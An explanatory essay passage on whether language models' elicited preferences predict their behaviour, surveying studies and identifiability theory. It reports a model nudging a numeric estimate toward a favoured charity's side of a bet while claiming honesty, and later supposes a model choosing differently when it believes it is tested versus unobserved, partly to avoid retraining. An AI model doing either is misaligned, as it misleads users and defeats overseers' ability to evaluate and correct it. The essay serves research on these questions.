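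Zhou and Ackerman favour the remaining explanation, that these preferences don't motivate the models. If they did, larger differences in utility should have produced larger differences in quality, but there was no reliable trend. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. The only exception was the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, where the win rate was 57.3%. According to Ackerman's post, this came entirely from the policy outcomes, where models seemed to write worse for low-ranked policies rather than better for high-ranked ones. Together with the result for harmful outcomes, this hints that a model's aversions may affect its work even if its attractions don't.

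### Advice, refusals and reading tests

A few months earlier, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had found a closer link. They asked five models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and ranked the recipients from the answers. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rank correlation between a model's preferences and its advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had \$100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91.

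The advice question is very similar to the preference question, since the model again picks one of two recipients. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinions.

Refusals are less like the original choices, because refusal wasn't one of the options. Slama and colleagues counted how many times they had to repeat a question about donations before the model answered it. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Training to avoid controversy could explain both the low rankings and the refusals. In that case the preferences wouldn't cause the refusals, but a forecaster could still use one to predict the other as long as the same training produces both.

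The link was much weaker for the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship.

The effect was smaller than those correlations suggest. One of the two models was 88.9% accurate for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% accurate for its most preferred. Each recipient's score was an average over 9,427 questions, which removes most of the noise, so even a tiny difference can put the recipients in a fairly consistent order. Knowing the recipient would hardly help predict whether a single answer was right. On longer tasks that required web searches, programming or hacking, Slama and colleagues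 found no effect, though they warn that they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

The two studies are compatible, because Zhou and Ackerman's judges could easily have missed an effect this small on essay quality. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may push them to do good work regardless of who benefits.

### When the answer decides the outcome

Newer models' answers sometimes depend on the outcomes attached to them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found this with questions such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate but mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one example, the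 good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. In its summarised reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million and finally 36 million, alongside assertions that the estimate was honest.

As in the writing competition, only the outcome changed between prompts. But a slightly lower number is enough to decide the bet, so $\Delta p$ is close to 1 and almost no effort is needed, whereas a better essay may still lose. An agent could therefore respond to the bet and ignore the competition without any change in its preferences. However, the causes were simply good or bad, so the bet doesn't show that a model's detailed ranking of outcomes matters.

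Betley and colleagues tested finer preferences by asking models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, they asked the same models to pick one of two activities completely at random. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model had access to a clock, which it could have used as a source of randomness, and to 0.14 when it had a coin-flipping tool. With the clock, models often decided what an odd or even number would mean only after seeing the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when they reasoned at maximum length, so even the link between ratings and random picks depends on how the model arrives at its answer.

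In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues measured effort more directly. They asked models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The number of attempts correlated with the model's stated liking for a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were fewer than 20 recipients, so the lowest correlation could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that preferences may affect how long a model keeps trying even where they don't affect how well it writes.

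*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) asked older models how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose and correlated at about 0.33 with the judged quality of its work. When a reader raised this paper as a counterexample, Ackerman pointed out that it varies the task rather than the outcome, so a model's rating may partly be a prediction of how well it will do. For instance, a low rating for counting to a billion may just mean the model can't do it.

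### Goals, beliefs and competence

Behaviour depends on what an agent wants, what it believes and how well it plans, so an observer can mistake one for another. Abels and colleagues address this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* by estimating an agent's preferences and planning errors together.

Suppose two people share a pond, and one of them can take 6 fish today and leave none for tomorrow, or take 4 on each day. Someone who takes 6 may be greedy at the other person's expense. Or they may care only about their own catch but fail to look beyond today, since taking 4 on each day would give them 8 fish. They may also look ahead but give tomorrow's fish a weight of $\delta$, and so take 6 if $4 + 4\delta < 6$, or $\delta < 0.5$. A reminder about tomorrow might change the behaviour of someone who forgot to look ahead, but not of someone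 who heavily discounts the future.

Abels and colleagues' model includes such a discount factor and a probability that the agent plans only one step ahead, and allows for random errors and a tendency to repeat earlier actions. They applied it to language models playing three games in which individual and group interests conflict, one of which involves a shared resource like the pond. Preferences elicited with standard choice tasks didn't consistently predict play in the games, but the models of preferences and planning that they fitted in one game retained some predictive value in the others.

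### Maximising R or minimising −R

The assumptions in such a model are unavoidable. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function $R$, which scores the agent's actions, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

Suppose a reward function $R$ gives option a a reward of 3 and option b a reward of 1. An agent that maximises $R$ chooses a. Under $-R$, a scores −3 and b scores −1, so an agent that minimises $-R$ also chooses a. The same is true for every other choice, so the two agents behave identically in every environment, although they have opposite reward functions. A third agent could have no goals and follow a fixed rule that produces the same actions. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some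 planner maps that reward function to that behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not lead to the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Turning a maximiser of $R$ into a minimiser of $-R$ takes only two changes of sign, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The agent with no goals is simpler still, because its program needs to contain only the behaviour. A realistic account of a person would also have to specify each of their biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is therefore longer than the unrealistic ones, though they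 call this step a conjecture.

This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the same agent with the same planner, because all the explanations imply the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann in fact assume that the observer can already predict the agent perfectly. The ambiguity matters when someone uses the inferred goals for another purpose, such as building an assistant to pursue them, or when the planner changes. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. A year of lessons would probably lead to more wins in the first case but not in the second.

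Zhou and Ackerman's results have a similar pair of possible explanations. The models may have the fitted preferences but fail to connect them with the quality of an essay. Or they may have no such goals and rank outcomes only when asked, perhaps by imitating how people rank them. Both explanations fit the accurate forecasts of held-out choices and the 51.2% result, but they lead to different predictions about a later model that plans better.

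Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing between such explanations requires "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Experiments can also help by changing one component at a time. For example, researchers could convince a model that the sponsor is real without changing the task or the prize.

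### What a perfect planner leaves open

Goals can remain ambiguous even when the observer knows exactly how the agent plans. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. It considers an agent that acts repeatedly. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ and receives the reward $R(s,a,s')$. The agent gives each reward $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before.

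One kind of agent they study chooses better actions more often, according to a logit formula like the one for a language model's tokens. If the observer knows how noisy the agent is, its choices reveal $A(s,a)$, the difference in value between action $a$ and the best action in that state. The average reward for the action is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S')] = A(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(S')],$$

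where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The choices don't reveal $V$, because the agent only ever compares actions available in the same state. Any $V$ that is zero wherever the process ends gives a reward function that fits the behaviour equally well.

This first ambiguity does not affect forecasts. Changing $V$ changes the total reward of every plan from a given starting point by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this holds in any environment, provided the agent discounts the future at the same rate.

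The second ambiguity can make a forecast wrong. The formula determines only the average reward over the states an action may lead to, and different rewards can have the same average. Suppose a robot can reach its destination through a corridor, for a reward of 3, or by a shortcut that is wet half the time. Its choices reveal that the shortcut is worth 4 on average. In the rainy season, the shortcut is wet 90% of the time, so that average is no longer enough to predict which route the robot will take.

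| Reward if dry | Reward if wet | Average, wet 50% of the time | Average, wet 90% of the time | Route the robot favours in the rainy season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Shortcut |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | Corridor |
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | Shortcut |

All three reward functions predict the robot's old behaviour perfectly. The new average could be any number. For example, it is zero if the dry reward is 9 and the wet reward is −1. If the shortcut starts leading somewhere new, the old data don't constrain the reward for arriving there.

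Skalse and colleagues' general test is that an ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result. The ambiguity left by the robot's old choices is harmless for predicting its choices at the same chance of rain, but not for predicting them in the rainy season. Observing the robot at two different chances of rain would determine both rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity would still remain, because a maximiser of $R$ and a minimiser of $-R$ behave identically at any chance of rain.

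### When the same option counts as two

The robot's observer knows that wet and dry are the conditions that matter, but someone forecasting a language model's choices has to decide which differences between situations create a new option. Suppose a model chooses x over y when it thinks researchers are testing it, and y over x when it thinks nobody is watching. As with coffee and tea, describing the options more finely removes the contradiction. If "x when tested" and "x when unobserved" are different options, the model satisfies every axiom. These four utilities, for example, fit all its choices.

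| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| When tested | 2 | 1 |
| When unobserved | 1 | 2 |

Researchers then can't infer anything about the other row from a perfect record in tests, because no menu contains options from both rows and so no chain of revealed preferences can connect them. Asking the model during a test what it would choose unobserved doesn't help, because its answer is another choice made under test. Researchers would have to observe the model when it believes nobody is watching.

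The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on such distinctions in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice denies that these preferences form a cycle. He says that staying at home after turning down mountaineering is cowardly, so it is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. If Maurice can always draw such distinctions, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, so Maurice needs to show that it is rational to care about this kind of cowardice.

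Broome's rule gives the axioms content again, but it requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. It may also allow the distinction between tested and unobserved choices. If developers retrain models that choose y in tests, choosing y has different consequences when they are watching, and a model that cares about those consequences has a reason to treat tested and unobserved choices differently. A forecaster also needs to know what the agent actually responds to, whether or not it should. If a model's choices depend on whether an option is labelled A or B, a forecast that ignores the labels will fail, even if that dependence is irrational.

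### A utility function for any behaviour

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, responds to the claim that advanced AI systems will pursue goals because agents that violate the axioms of expected utility can be exploited. Shah objected that any behaviour fits some utility function if the function is defined over entire histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if every history in which it twitches at each moment has a utility of 1 and all others have a utility of 0. Armstrong and Mindermann use nearly the same device, a reward of 1 for whatever action the agent takes and 0 for any other.

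One reply is that a forecaster can fix the list of options before looking at the data. GARP is a real test of a shopper's choices because the options are fixed as quantities of bread and milk, and nobody can add "bread on a Tuesday" after seeing a violation. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed their 500 outcomes in advance, so their finding that the largest models' preferences contained few cycles was a real discovery.

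Another reply is to count a utility function as an explanation only if it is much shorter than the behaviour it explains. The robot's utility function fails this test because it just repeats a description of what the robot does, while a table of 500 utilities passes because it gives a forecast for each of 124,750 pairs. The test is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that simplicity can't distinguish a maximiser of $R$ from a minimiser of $-R$, since it only measures how well a utility function summarises an agent's choices.

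Neither reply guarantees that the same utilities apply in a new setting. Someone could defend the consistency of Zhou and Ackerman's models by treating "60 pandas saved, as an answer to a question" and "60 pandas saved, as a prize for an essay" as different options. The models would then be consistent, but utilities fitted to the first option would not predict behaviour involving the second.
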